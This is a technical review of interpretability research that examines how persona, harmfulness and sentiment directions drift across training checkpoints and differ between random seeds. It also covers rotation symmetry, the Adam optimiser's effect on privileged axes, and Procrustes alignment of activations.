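The researchers extracted the evil vector from the finished model in three ways, using character descriptions, dialogues and short narratives, and every pair of vectors had a cosine below 0.5. When they switched to a different judge model, the vectors for the same trait had a cosine of at least 0.93. Changing the prompt format therefore rotated the evil vector by more than 60°, compared with about 73° over nearly all of pretraining.

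### Why early vectors still steer the finished model

The researchers steer a model by adding a persona vector to its residual stream as it writes, and a judge scores how strongly the output shows the trait. Vectors from very early checkpoints still steered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which had been through all the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but vectors from later checkpoints worked better.

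A vector can steer a model even if its cosine with the final direction is only 0.3. For the evil trait, the researchers added a vector 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. With a cosine of 0.3, this moves the activation along the final direction by about 0.17 times the typical activation length. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to the final direction and may have little effect on the trait. Successful steering, like high probe accuracy, therefore does not show that a direction has stayed in place.

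In a separate test, the researchers steered the checkpoints themselves. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and vectors computed after shuffling the labels also did little, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. The early vectors therefore contain information specific to each trait.

Several different directions may also produce the same trait. The vector from narratives raised evil scores in dialogues by 25.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the vector from dialogues raised them by 18.8, even though the cosine similarity between the two vectors is below 0.5. If many directions work, an early vector could steer the finished model without being close to the vector extracted from that model.

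Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint comes after 1.4% of pretraining, more than six times as far into training as the first usable one in OLMo. The vectors drifted less overall than in OLMo, which they attribute to the later starting point. Early vectors for most traits still steered the assistant version. The exception was evil, whose vectors had almost no effect if they were extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, so modest drift does not guarantee that a vector keeps working.

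OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B each come from a single training run. Their checkpoints show that a direction can keep part of its orientation over trillions of tokens, but a second run of OLMo might have an evil vector unrelated to the first run's early or final one. The other single-run studies below have the same limit.

### Harmfulness directions in OLMo

Maruyama and Pace, in a research post on the forum LessWrong, tracked a different concept in the same model. At each of 39 checkpoints, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, both for harm in general and for seven categories such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They used 1,000 harmful requests per category and read the activations at layer 15 every time. They also used the same requests at every checkpoint, so changes in the text cannot explain the movement.

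Checkpoints closer together in training always had more similar directions than checkpoints farther apart. The similarity also fell in steps, which separated the directions into three groups, from early and middle pretraining, from late pretraining, and from after assistant training. The largest single change came at the start of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The gaps between checkpoints grew from 1,000 steps to 100,000, which could create false boundaries between groups, but Maruyama and Pace point out that the boundaries within pretraining fall inside evenly spaced stretches. They cannot rule out a spacing effect for the jump at fine-tuning because they do not know how many steps it took.

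The directions for all seven categories moved in nearly the same pattern, and the average activation for harmless requests shifted at the same points in training. This suggests that much of the drift is a change in the whole activation space that moves every concept together. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single map between checkpoints could account for most of it. The same question applies to a rotation fitted between early and late Pythia checkpoints.

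Their results also show that an early direction may not represent the intended concept. They scored directions by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On requests like those used to compute the direction, AUROC was already about 0.9 at or near initialization. An untrained network cannot understand harm, so the direction must have separated the requests by their words. When a language model rewrote the test requests with different vocabulary, the early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The angle between the directions at step 0 and step 500,000 therefore doesn't show whether the direction has gone from tracking vocabulary to tracking meaning.

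In an earlier draft of the post, Maruyama and Pace also tested a direction from one checkpoint on all the others. They measured AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of the scores and so avoids the threshold problem that affects transferred accuracy. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but much less well after assistant training. Directions from about step 80,000 on worked on later pretraining checkpoints and on the assistant models.

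In a control experiment in their draft, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels twenty times. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but individual scores varied widely at late checkpoints. Late activations are so well organised that an arbitrary direction can separate harmful from harmless requests by luck. This may be why even the direction from the untrained network reached a high AUROC at late checkpoints. A single high transfer score at a late checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the direction was preserved.

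### When steering begins to work

Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions taken from pretraining checkpoints could steer the finished assistant only from about step 100,000, roughly 7% of the way through pretraining. This was about thirty times later than the first useful persona vectors in the same model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent or didn't change how often the model refused requests. But they tested directions from only six checkpoints, so useful directions could have appeared well before step 100,000. They also chose layer 15 because it worked best in the finished assistant, which favours late directions, and they judged success by refusals, which depend on more than whether the model recognises harm.

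Steering began to work far later in CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints 15,000 steps apart, briefly fine-tuning each on dialogue before looking for directions for six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which its effect rose sharply, although the model could express anger when prompted well before then. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave inconclusive results even at the end.

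She and colleagues also compared each emotion's vectors across checkpoints at layer 28. The cosine similarity dropped suddenly around the time steering began to work, and it dropped earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. The model may have reorganised its representation of anger, with the new direction being the first one that steering could use. Alternatively, the early vectors may have been mostly noise. Before 48% of training, the anger vectors hardly matched the model's activations at any layer.

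The researchers' method for finding vectors may also have contributed to the sudden drop. They took the first principal component of the differences between paired texts, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. If two directions have nearly equal variance, a small change in the model can swap their order and turn the vector by up to 90°. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a method that does not fix it can give a cosine near −1 for two almost identical directions. A difference of means has neither problem, which may be one reason the OLMo vectors changed more gradually.

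Steering strength could also explain part of the difference in timing. Moskvoretskii et al. scaled each vector to the typical length of the activations at the checkpoint they were steering, because that length varies greatly early in training. She et al. used a multiplier of 40 in all their emotion experiments. A fixed steering strength can be too weak at one checkpoint and strong enough at another, even if the direction is equally good at both.

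## Why do two seeds put the same concept in different directions?

Two models trained from different seeds can both learn to recognise positive sentiment and still represent it along unrelated directions. The main cause is that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream leaves its predictions unchanged. Training therefore only weakly favors any one orientation, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a run ends up with.

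### Rotating a whole model

A rotation turns the activation space without changing any length or any angle between vectors. Written as a matrix R, it satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector alone, so multiplying by Rᵀ undoes the turn. Suppose every activation h becomes Rh. The model still computes the same function if its weights change to match:

- A matrix W that reads from the residual stream computes Wh. With WRᵀ in its place, the model computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh.
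- A matrix W that writes to the stream adds Wx, for some input x. With RW in its place, the model adds RWx, which is the old contribution turned by R. Each embedding e becomes Re.

R rotates every term in the stream's running sum, so it rotates the sum too, and each block reads the same values as before. The next-token scores are also read from the stream, so the predictions stay the same.

Transformers also rescale the stream before using it. The simplest method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. A rotation preserves that length. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the exact result for transformers of this kind.

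In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether rotating the residual stream affects a trained model's loss. They used a model with 200 million parameters and a version of RMSNorm, and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the stream. The test loss was about 3.02, and the rotation changed it far less than training from a different seed did.

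### An example with two numbers

Let model A have activations of two numbers, and let model B be model A turned by about 53°, with

R = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A later layer in each model reads sentiment from the stream.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive review | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Average negative review | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
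| Sentiment direction (difference of means) | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Weights that read sentiment | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Score of the average positive review | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the average negative review | 0 | 0 |

The two models give every review the same label, but the cosine between their sentiment directions is only 0.6. Model A's weights, with a threshold of 1, separate its own positive and negative averages. The same weights give model B's averages scores of 0.4 and −0.8. Both are below the threshold, so model A's classifier labels both averages negative.

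### From turned copies to separate runs

The argument for real training runs has to be about probabilities, because two real runs are not rotated copies of each other. If each starting weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the probability of a whole set of weights depends only on the sum of their squares. A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so a starting model and its rotated copy are equally likely.

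Plain gradient descent then keeps the two copies related by the same turn, R. It moves each weight against its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Turning the model turns its gradient in the same way. In the example, suppose a batch of text gives model A's reading weights a gradient of (0.5, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.1). Model B's gradient on the same batch is (1.1, −0.2), and its weights move to (0.49, 0.82), which is exactly (0.95, 0.1) turned by R. Momentum, which adds up past gradients, doesn't change this. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves the same property for models built from a product of two matrices.

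So for any rotation R, a run that ends with sentiment along v is as likely as a run, on the same text in the same order, that ends with sentiment along Rv. A run is therefore equally likely to end with the concept pointing in any direction. A second seed's direction is drawn independently, so the cosine between the two has the same distribution as the cosine between two random directions. In 768 dimensions, its expected absolute value is 0.029, even if both models have learned the concept perfectly.

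This simple chance level is the right one for comparing two seeds, because the symmetry also randomly rotates the few directions along which activations vary most. Within one model, unrelated directions overlap more than this level.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly note that sentences and their translations can have the same pattern of distances without sharing directions. In networks trained on two artificial languages, shared directions appeared when the training text contained enough mixed-language sentences. Runs from different seeds have no comparable link between their coordinates.

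### Normalisation layers

BERT and Pythia both use LayerNorm, which is less symmetrical than RMSNorm with a single scale:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + β

Here γ is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate, β is a list of learned offsets, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Subtracting the mean removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore considers only the rotations that keep this direction fixed, which leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions free to rotate.

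The gains restrict the symmetry much more. Gains of (2, 1) in model A would stretch its activations along the first axis. Model B would need to stretch its activations along (0.6, 0.8), which no pair of gains can do. Gains normally all start at 1, so they restrict the symmetry only once training makes them unequal.

Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* which coordinate changes leave a model's outputs exactly the same when the gains differ. In a LayerNorm model, you can reorder the coordinates in any way and flip all their signs at once. In an RMSNorm model with separate gains, you can also flip individual signs. Reordering BERT-base's coordinates changed its outputs by about 0.00002, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed its outputs by 105.8.

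In models such as Pythia, one can recover much of the lost freedom to rotate the stream by rewriting the weights in an equivalent form. Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so one can merge the gains into the matrix that reads it and rotate the merged matrix as before. BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, so its gains cannot be merged this way. But even in a Pythia model, training adjusts the gains and the matrices separately, so the rotation argument is only approximate.

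### The Adam optimiser

Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, including both suites here, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size. At the first step, this makes every weight move by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example, model A's reading weights would go from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) and model B's from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.9). The models would then score the average positive review at 1.9 and 2.18, so they would no longer compute the same function.

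Singh observed this inside the attention heads of trained transformers, rather than in the residual stream. Each pair of models started with attention weights that differed only by a rotation that had no effect on the output. The two models stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent, but diverged at the first step with Adam. By the end of training, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%.

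There is also direct evidence that training favours the residual stream's own axes. If each feature lay along a random direction, the entries of one activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) of 3. Elhage and colleagues found far higher kurtosis in their 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. When they applied a random rotation to the activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

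The extreme values persisted after the researchers removed LayerNorm's mean subtraction and separate gains, so LayerNorm was not responsible. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The extreme values appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, but not in the stream itself. This led them to suspect Adam, though they did not test another optimiser.

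In the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on short children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which limits the test to small models.

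The preferred axes appear to be a side effect that the model doesn't need. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models reached the same loss as the ordinary model, even when every read and write used a different rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained worse after a random rotation, including on a 124-million-parameter language model. But that rotation mixed all the model's weights together across layers, a much more drastic change than rotating the residual stream.

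### Why preferred axes do not make raw directions agree

Adam favours the axes, but it treats every axis the same way. Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream reorders Adam's running estimates along with the weights, and training proceeds as before. A starting model and its reordered copy are also equally likely. So the argument about separate runs still works with reorderings in place of rotations, with or without LayerNorm.

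In the most extreme case, each run puts sentiment entirely on one coordinate. If the first run uses coordinate 17, the second is equally likely to use any of the 768. The cosine between the two directions is then 1 or −1 with probability 1/768, and 0 otherwise. Its average square is 1/768, the same as for two random directions. The average is the same for less extreme directions, unless both lie largely along the direction whose coordinates are all equal. Preferred axes therefore produce more cosines that are exactly zero and more of the rare large ones, but hardly change their typical size.

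The axes might make two models easier to match after reordering their coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured this on 627 sentences. They paired each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then checked the correlation on held-out sentences. Two Pythia 160M runs with different seeds scored 0.30, the highest of the 12 model pairs that included Pythia 160M. The average over the 12 pairs was 0.27, and it fell only to 0.25 when they first rotated one model's representations at random.

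The stream's own axes are therefore slightly better than arbitrary ones, but a rotation fitted to the two models did far better than either. The advantage of the stream's axes over arbitrary ones is mostly learned. Across seed pairs at all five PolyPythias sizes, it averaged 0.003 at step 0, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end of training, with the largest rise after about step 30,000. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) likewise found that the raw coordinates of nine Pythia 70M runs differ by what looks like a random rotation.

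### Neurons in the feed-forward blocks

Inside a feed-forward block, the axes do have a special role. The block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by another matrix to write the result. The numbers in between are called neurons. A common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so rotating the neurons changes what the block computes, but reordering them does not.

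Two seeds might therefore learn some of the same neurons in a different order. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested this in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds by computing the correlation between every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models, and these usually had a clear interpretation.

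*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% still had counterparts at later checkpoints. Disabling them raised the loss significantly. But at least 95% of neurons had no match that met Gurnee and colleagues' standard. There is even less reason to expect a concept direction in the residual stream to reappear in the same coordinates, because the stream lacks the activation function that ties neurons to their axes.

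### Different seeds in MultiBERTs

MultiBERTs gives the clearest measurement of seed-to-seed differences in raw coordinates. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the five runs' probes at the same step and found angles above 80° for all nine tasks throughout training. The following chance angles assume that each probe uses as many dimensions as it has classes:

| Task | Classes | Chance angle |
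|---|---|---|
| Semantic tags | 69 | about 75° |
| Parts of speech | 51 | about 77° |
| Named entities | 37 | about 79° |
| Syntactic dependencies | 36 | about 79° |
| Topic | 20 | about 82° |
| Logical inference | 3 | about 87° |
| Sentiment, coreference, question answering | 2 | about 88° |

Angles above 80° are less decisive for sentiment than for the tasks with many classes. An angle of 81° has a cosine of 0.16, about four times what chance predicts, so a published lower bound of 80° does not rule out a weak similarity between two seeds' sentiment probes.

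The training penalty that favours few non-zero weights also makes the probes' directions depend on the coordinate axes. All the classes share one scale per coordinate, so a probe can drop whole coordinates, and two probes that have no coordinates in common are exactly 90° apart. This may push some measured angles above the chance values in the table.

The layers from which the probes drew most of their information varied little between seeds. Two runs may therefore represent sentiment at about the same layer but in unrelated directions.

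### Starting weights and data order

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the MultiBERTs at step 20,000 with their own EarlyBERTs, which have the same starting weights. The probes were around 60° apart, much closer than chance for every task. If every angle between two subspaces is 60°, a vector in one keeps a quarter of its squared length when projected onto the other. By chance, it would keep about 7% for parts of speech and 0.3% for sentiment.

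Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the starting weights affect the subspaces more than minor differences in training data do. The comparison between seeds does not establish this on its own, because an ordinary MultiBERTs seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. Their five new runs come closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights, since they describe training them "on the same data in the same order". If this means that all five runs processed the same sequence of batches, as seems likely, then the angles above 80° between those runs come almost entirely from the starting weights.

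The symmetry argument predicts this. Different starting weights give each run its own random orientation, and identical data cannot align them. Runs with the same starting weights also start with the same orientation, and the data can only move them away from it. Based on vision networks, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests a possible mechanism in which later layers adopt the coordinates that the first, nearly random layers pass down through the residual stream.

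Data still matters a great deal. Using a different copy of much the same text turned the probes by 60° within the first 1% of training. That is more than the angle between neighbouring checkpoints of one run during the fastest learning, which is about 45°. The new runs presumably did not reproduce Google's exact batches, so the 60° probably reflects data order as well as content.

Sharing a starting point can have a much stronger effect when that point comes late in training. Sweeney compared models fine-tuned from the same fully trained base, in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, and found that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their original positions. Training has much more to change when it starts from random weights. Two runs that branch from a partly trained checkpoint might fall somewhere in between.

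The new MultiBERTs runs stopped at step 40,000 of two million, so we don't know whether the angle would stay at 60° as the learning rate falls or grow until the directions look as unrelated as those of two different seeds. The three 160M PolyPythias runs that share the original model's starting weights but use a different data order continue to the end of training, so they could settle the question.

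## Do two seeds agree once their coordinates are aligned?

Two seeds agree much better after a rotation maps one model's activations onto the other's. In nine Pythia 70M runs, a fitted rotation turned a failed reconstruction of another seed's activations into a good one. But individual features still agree only partly after the rotation, and nobody seems to have published the same test for probes.

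### Fitting the rotation

The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best carries one set of points onto another. The points have to come in pairs, so both models process the same text, and row i of each model's activation matrix holds the activation for the same token. The rotation then takes four steps:

1. Subtract each model's average activation from its rows. Call the centred matrices X for model A and Y for model B.
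2. Multiply them to get M = XᵀY, a d × d matrix that records how each of A's coordinates varies with each of B's.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values.
4. The best rotation is R = VUᵀ.

The best R minimises the sum of |Rx − y|² over all tokens, where x and y are matching rows. A rotation preserves lengths, so this sum equals the total of |x|² plus the total of |y|² minus 2·tr(RM), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximises tr(RM), which equals tr(S·VᵀRU). Because VᵀRU is also a rotation, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when VᵀRU is the identity, which gives R = VUᵀ. This solution may include a reflection, which also preserves lengths and angles, so "rotation" here covers both.

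In the earlier example, model B is model A rotated by about 53°. After centring, the average positive and negative reviews are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in model A and (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) in model B. Then M = [1.2, 1.6; 0, 0], with singular values of 2 and 0. The nonzero value means that R must map (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The zero means that the rest of R is undetermined. R could map (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6), which is correct, or to (0.8, −0.6), and both fit the two averages perfectly. Adding a long and a short review, at (1, 2) and (1, 0) in model A before centring, makes both singular values 2 and leaves only the correct rotation.

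### Carrying a direction across

A difference of means v in model A becomes Rv in model B, and a probe's weights w become Rw. The probe's threshold also needs adjusting, because the two models have different average activations. A researcher can then compute the cosine between Rv and model B's own direction, or apply the transferred probe to model B and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on model B.

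In an affine map, y = Px + b, the matrix P can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, and b shifts it. Mean differences and probe weights then no longer change in the same way. Suppose model B's first coordinate is always twice model A's and the second is the same in both. A mean difference of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) has to halve its first weight to give the same scores. It becomes (0.5, 1), which is 37° from (2, 1).

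Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train two maps between models A and B, one in each direction. They carry a steering vector from A to B with the matrix of the A-to-B map. To reuse A's probe on B, they map B's activations back to A and apply the probe there. If the map is a rotation, the same matrix carries both steering vectors and probes, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose.

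### Why the fit needs held-out text

In 512 dimensions, a rotation has 130,816 free parameters and an affine map has 262,656, so either can fit the text used to estimate it even if the two models are unrelated. An affine map can match 513 tokens of noise exactly. A rotation fitted to 512 tokens of unrelated noise would explain about half of the variance in those tokens. On new tokens its explained variance would be about −1, because the rotated noise would double the error relative to predicting the mean.

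The alignment map needs to be fit on some documents and scored on others. Splitting by token isn't enough, since neighbouring tokens share a context. If the aim is to test a sentiment probe, the labelled reviews also need to stay out of the fit, because a map trained with the task's own labels can learn the classification instead of revealing a shared geometry. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear classifier keeps its performance when applied to a different model's embeddings through an affine map, but task supervision shaped that map, so the result is limited evidence of a shared geometry.

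Another control is to shuffle the pairs, so that each activation from model A is matched with model B's activation for the wrong text, then repeat the analysis and compare the scores. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* for language models that had each trained on a single language. They measured similarity with linear CKA, which needs no fitted map and equals 1 when one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Across 36 language pairs, translated sentences scored 0.78 on average at the last layer, against 0.17 for mismatched sentences. The scores for aligned words were 0.38 and 0.03, so the choice of what to average changes both the score and its chance level.

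The models in that study differed in language, vocabulary and training text, so they were less alike than two seeds. Even so, a single rotation fitted on translated sentences aligned them. Affine maps and small neural networks reconstructed the activations with less error but were worse at matching sentences to their translations. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the rotation preserving angles, which the matching depends on. They also rotated activations from the English model and inserted them into the German model as it completed factual sentences. The German model usually switched to the English model's answer.

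This supports using rotations more strongly than reconstruction error alone does, and it suggests starting with a rotation when comparing seeds. But a rotation can't correct for differences in scale between coordinates, which separate LayerNorm gains might produce. Reporting both maps on held-out text would show how much those differences matter.

### Directions along which activations barely vary

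The fitted rotation R is nearly arbitrary in directions where activations barely vary. The zero singular value in the example above is the extreme case. With real activations the small singular values are above zero, but noise can still determine the corresponding parts of R. If most of the variation in a 512-dimensional model is confined to 50 dimensions, the fit can look excellent even though R is close to meaningless in the other 462.

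This is a bigger problem for probes than for differences of means. In the earlier example, the probe has weights (1, 3), the difference of means is (1, 0.03), and the second number varies very little. If model B represents reviews in exactly the same way but the fitted map wrongly flips the sign of the second number, the map still explains 97% of the variance. The carried difference of means is about 3° from the right one. The carried probe has weights (1, −3), which is 143° away from the right one, although its accuracy falls only from 70% to 67%. Low cosines between carried and retrained probes may therefore reflect a poor fit in a few low-variance directions, and a carried probe can be accurate even if the map gets those directions wrong.

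The choice of alignment text determines which directions are barely active when the map is fitted. Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps between two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on general web text, then used them to transfer steering vectors meant to make a model respond in a given language. The smaller model responded in German to 81% of prompts with its own German vector and 79% with the one transferred from the larger model. For Hungarian the figures were 72% and 6%, and for Latvian 50% and 0%. Vectors for languages that were more common in the web text tended to transfer better, as would be expected if the text contained too little of the other languages to fit the map well for them. To transfer a sentiment direction between seeds, the alignment text should therefore contain plenty of positive and negative writing.

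### One seed's dictionary on another seed's activations

The most direct evidence on seeds comes from a single-author preprint by McCann, an independent researcher, on the public Pythia 70M runs with seeds 1 to 9. McCann trained a sparse dictionary on seed 1's residual stream and applied it to the activations of the other eight seeds at seven places in the network. The dictionary's encoder computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation, and its decoder reconstructs the activation by adding up one direction per feature, weighted by those strengths. If the seeds shared coordinates, seed 1's dictionary would work on the others unchanged.

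| Measure, range over the seven places | Raw coordinates | After a fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average firing correlation per feature | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a firing correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

In raw coordinates, the explained variance was negative at every point from the end of the third layer onward, so predicting the average activation would have been more accurate. After the rotation, the reconstruction was good everywhere, though it was best in the middle of the network and worst before the first layer, where activations vary along very few directions.

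McCann found the same pattern in a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters, trained to check whether brackets match. Five models with independent starting weights had a raw explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58, and rotation raised it to between 0.965 and 0.987.

The toy model also shows why explained variance is a weak test of agreement. McCann fed its dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the dictionary reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. In a separate set of toy models that shared their input and output weights, another seed's activations reached 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation, only slightly better than the noise, which contains no information about the text. A dictionary can evidently score well on anything with roughly the right mean and covariance. The jump in explained variance therefore shows that the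 rotation corrected the covariance, but it is much weaker evidence that the rotation matched the features.

Some of the gain may come from centring rather than rotation. Procrustes centres both sets of activations, and an uncorrected dictionary could do badly simply because the other seed has a different average activation. A version that corrected only the average would separate the two effects, but McCann does not report one. The preprint also mentions only one sample, of 256 sequences of 256 tokens, for both training and evaluating the dictionaries. A rotation could hardly overfit 65,536 independent tokens, but tokens from the same sequence are not independent. Evaluating on held-out text would show whether the rotation overfits.

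Firing correlations are harder to raise by accident, because a feature has to fire on the same tokens in both seeds. Shuffling the tokens of one seed would destroy the correlation but leave the mean and covariance unchanged. The rotation clearly helps, raising the correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. But agreement is far from complete, and in most places fewer than half of the features passed 0.5. McCann attributes the remaining disagreement to differences that a rotation cannot express, concentrated near the model's output. Rare features are another possible cause, since a rotation fitted to overall variance can misalign them with little increase in the fitting error. Saying that the two seeds have "the same features up to a rotation" would overstate these results.

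In the toy models, the seeds' activations agreed but their weights did not. McCann searched for a rotation and reordering that would make two seeds' weights match, but the largest error was over 260 times the preset threshold. The effect of disabling each component in one seed only moderately predicted the effect in the aligned seeds, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Two seeds can therefore have similar activations even when their components contribute differently.

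### Decoder directions that match without a rotation

One of McCann's results doesn't fit the rest. He trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia seed and paired decoder directions between seeds in raw coordinates. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. To explain this, McCann suggests that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

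The encoder and decoder work in the same activation space, so if seed 2's activations are a copy of seed 1's under a rotation R, a feature that seed 1 writes along a direction d should lie along Rd in seed 2. If R is random, d and Rd are almost perpendicular. The dictionary has 4,096 features, eight times the activation width, and the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions would have an average cosine of at most about 0.18. A raw match of 0.92 is therefore inconsistent with a random rotation between the seeds.

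A likely explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random numbers and did not move far. If two copies of a direction each turn independently by about 16° from a shared starting point, the cosine between them is 0.92. Features that never fire during training receive no updates, so they would match exactly across the dictionaries. Chen and colleagues excluded such features when they measured how far their own dictionary directions had moved from initialisation, because these features would all have a cosine of 1.

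The amount of training text makes this more plausible. Chen and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for a full dictionary run on Pythia, while the sample McCann describes has 65,536 tokens, though training may have gone over it many times. The toy dictionary's success on noise is also consistent with this, since a large set of nearly random directions can be combined to reconstruct almost anything.

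McCann does not state how he initialised the dictionaries, so this remains a guess, but it is easy to check. If the starting values are responsible, training the dictionaries again from different seeds should bring the raw match down to near 0.18. The stability of the dictionary method would not explain the match, because even a perfectly stable method should find different directions in a model trained from another seed. An EleutherAI post on dictionary seeds cites earlier work that found this type of dictionary (with a ReLU activation and a penalty on total firing) fairly stable when retrained, but that work compared dictionaries trained on one model.

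### Is the rotation uniformly random?

The symmetry argument predicts that all rotations between two seeds are about equally likely, a pattern called a Haar distribution. McCann concludes from two main pieces of evidence that the fitted rotations follow this distribution.

The fitted rotation R is, on average, about as far from the identity matrix I as a random rotation would be. The squared distance between R and I, summed over all entries, is 2d − 2·tr(R). The trace of a random rotation is usually within a few units of zero, so its distance from I is close to √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia 70M. The average over 56 fitted rotations (eight seed pairs at seven places) was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R also resemble those of a random rotation. They lie on a circle and can be described by their angles. McCann compared 28,672 of these angles with those of simulated random rotations and found no detectable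 difference (p ≈ 1.000).

These results rule out a rotation close to the identity, so the raw coordinates of the seeds don't line up, but they don't show that the rotations are uniformly distributed. For example, a map that shifts every coordinate by one place, with coordinate 512 becoming coordinate 1, has trace 0, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32.00. Its 512 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. It would pass both tests although nothing about it is random. McCann separately checked that the fitted rotations are not close to any reordering of the coordinates, but a fixed reordering expressed in a rotated basis would pass that check too. The eigenvalues don't show which directions R turns, and a uniform distribution requires those to be random as well.

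The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a single random rotation repel one another, so they are spaced much more evenly than independent draws. We would therefore expect a p-value near 1 even from rotations that are somewhat non-uniform.

Finally, the fitted rotation R would also look random if the seeds had nothing in common, because a Procrustes fit between two matrices of unrelated noise produces a uniformly random R. The evidence that the seeds are related comes from the reconstruction and firing results. De Varda and colleagues found a small advantage for the stream's own axes, which is compatible with these results because the tests would not detect such a weak tendency. In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists the claim first among the results he would like others to examine.

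### Steering another seed without a correction

McCann also computed three steering vectors at layer 3 of seed 1, for sentiment, which name a sentence favours, and large versus small numbers. He added each vector to the other seeds without rotating it. At every strength he tried, the effect on the other seeds' outputs was 1.8 to 10 times the effect within seed 1, which he calls "inverted" transfer.

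The measurement does not show an inversion. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much a change alters the predicted next-token probabilities and is never negative. A ratio of 5 means that the vector disturbed the other seed five times as much, and a vector that pushed the output towards nonsense would score as high as one that reversed the sentiment. We should not expect a random rotation to cause an inversion either, because it would leave the two seeds' directions nearly perpendicular.

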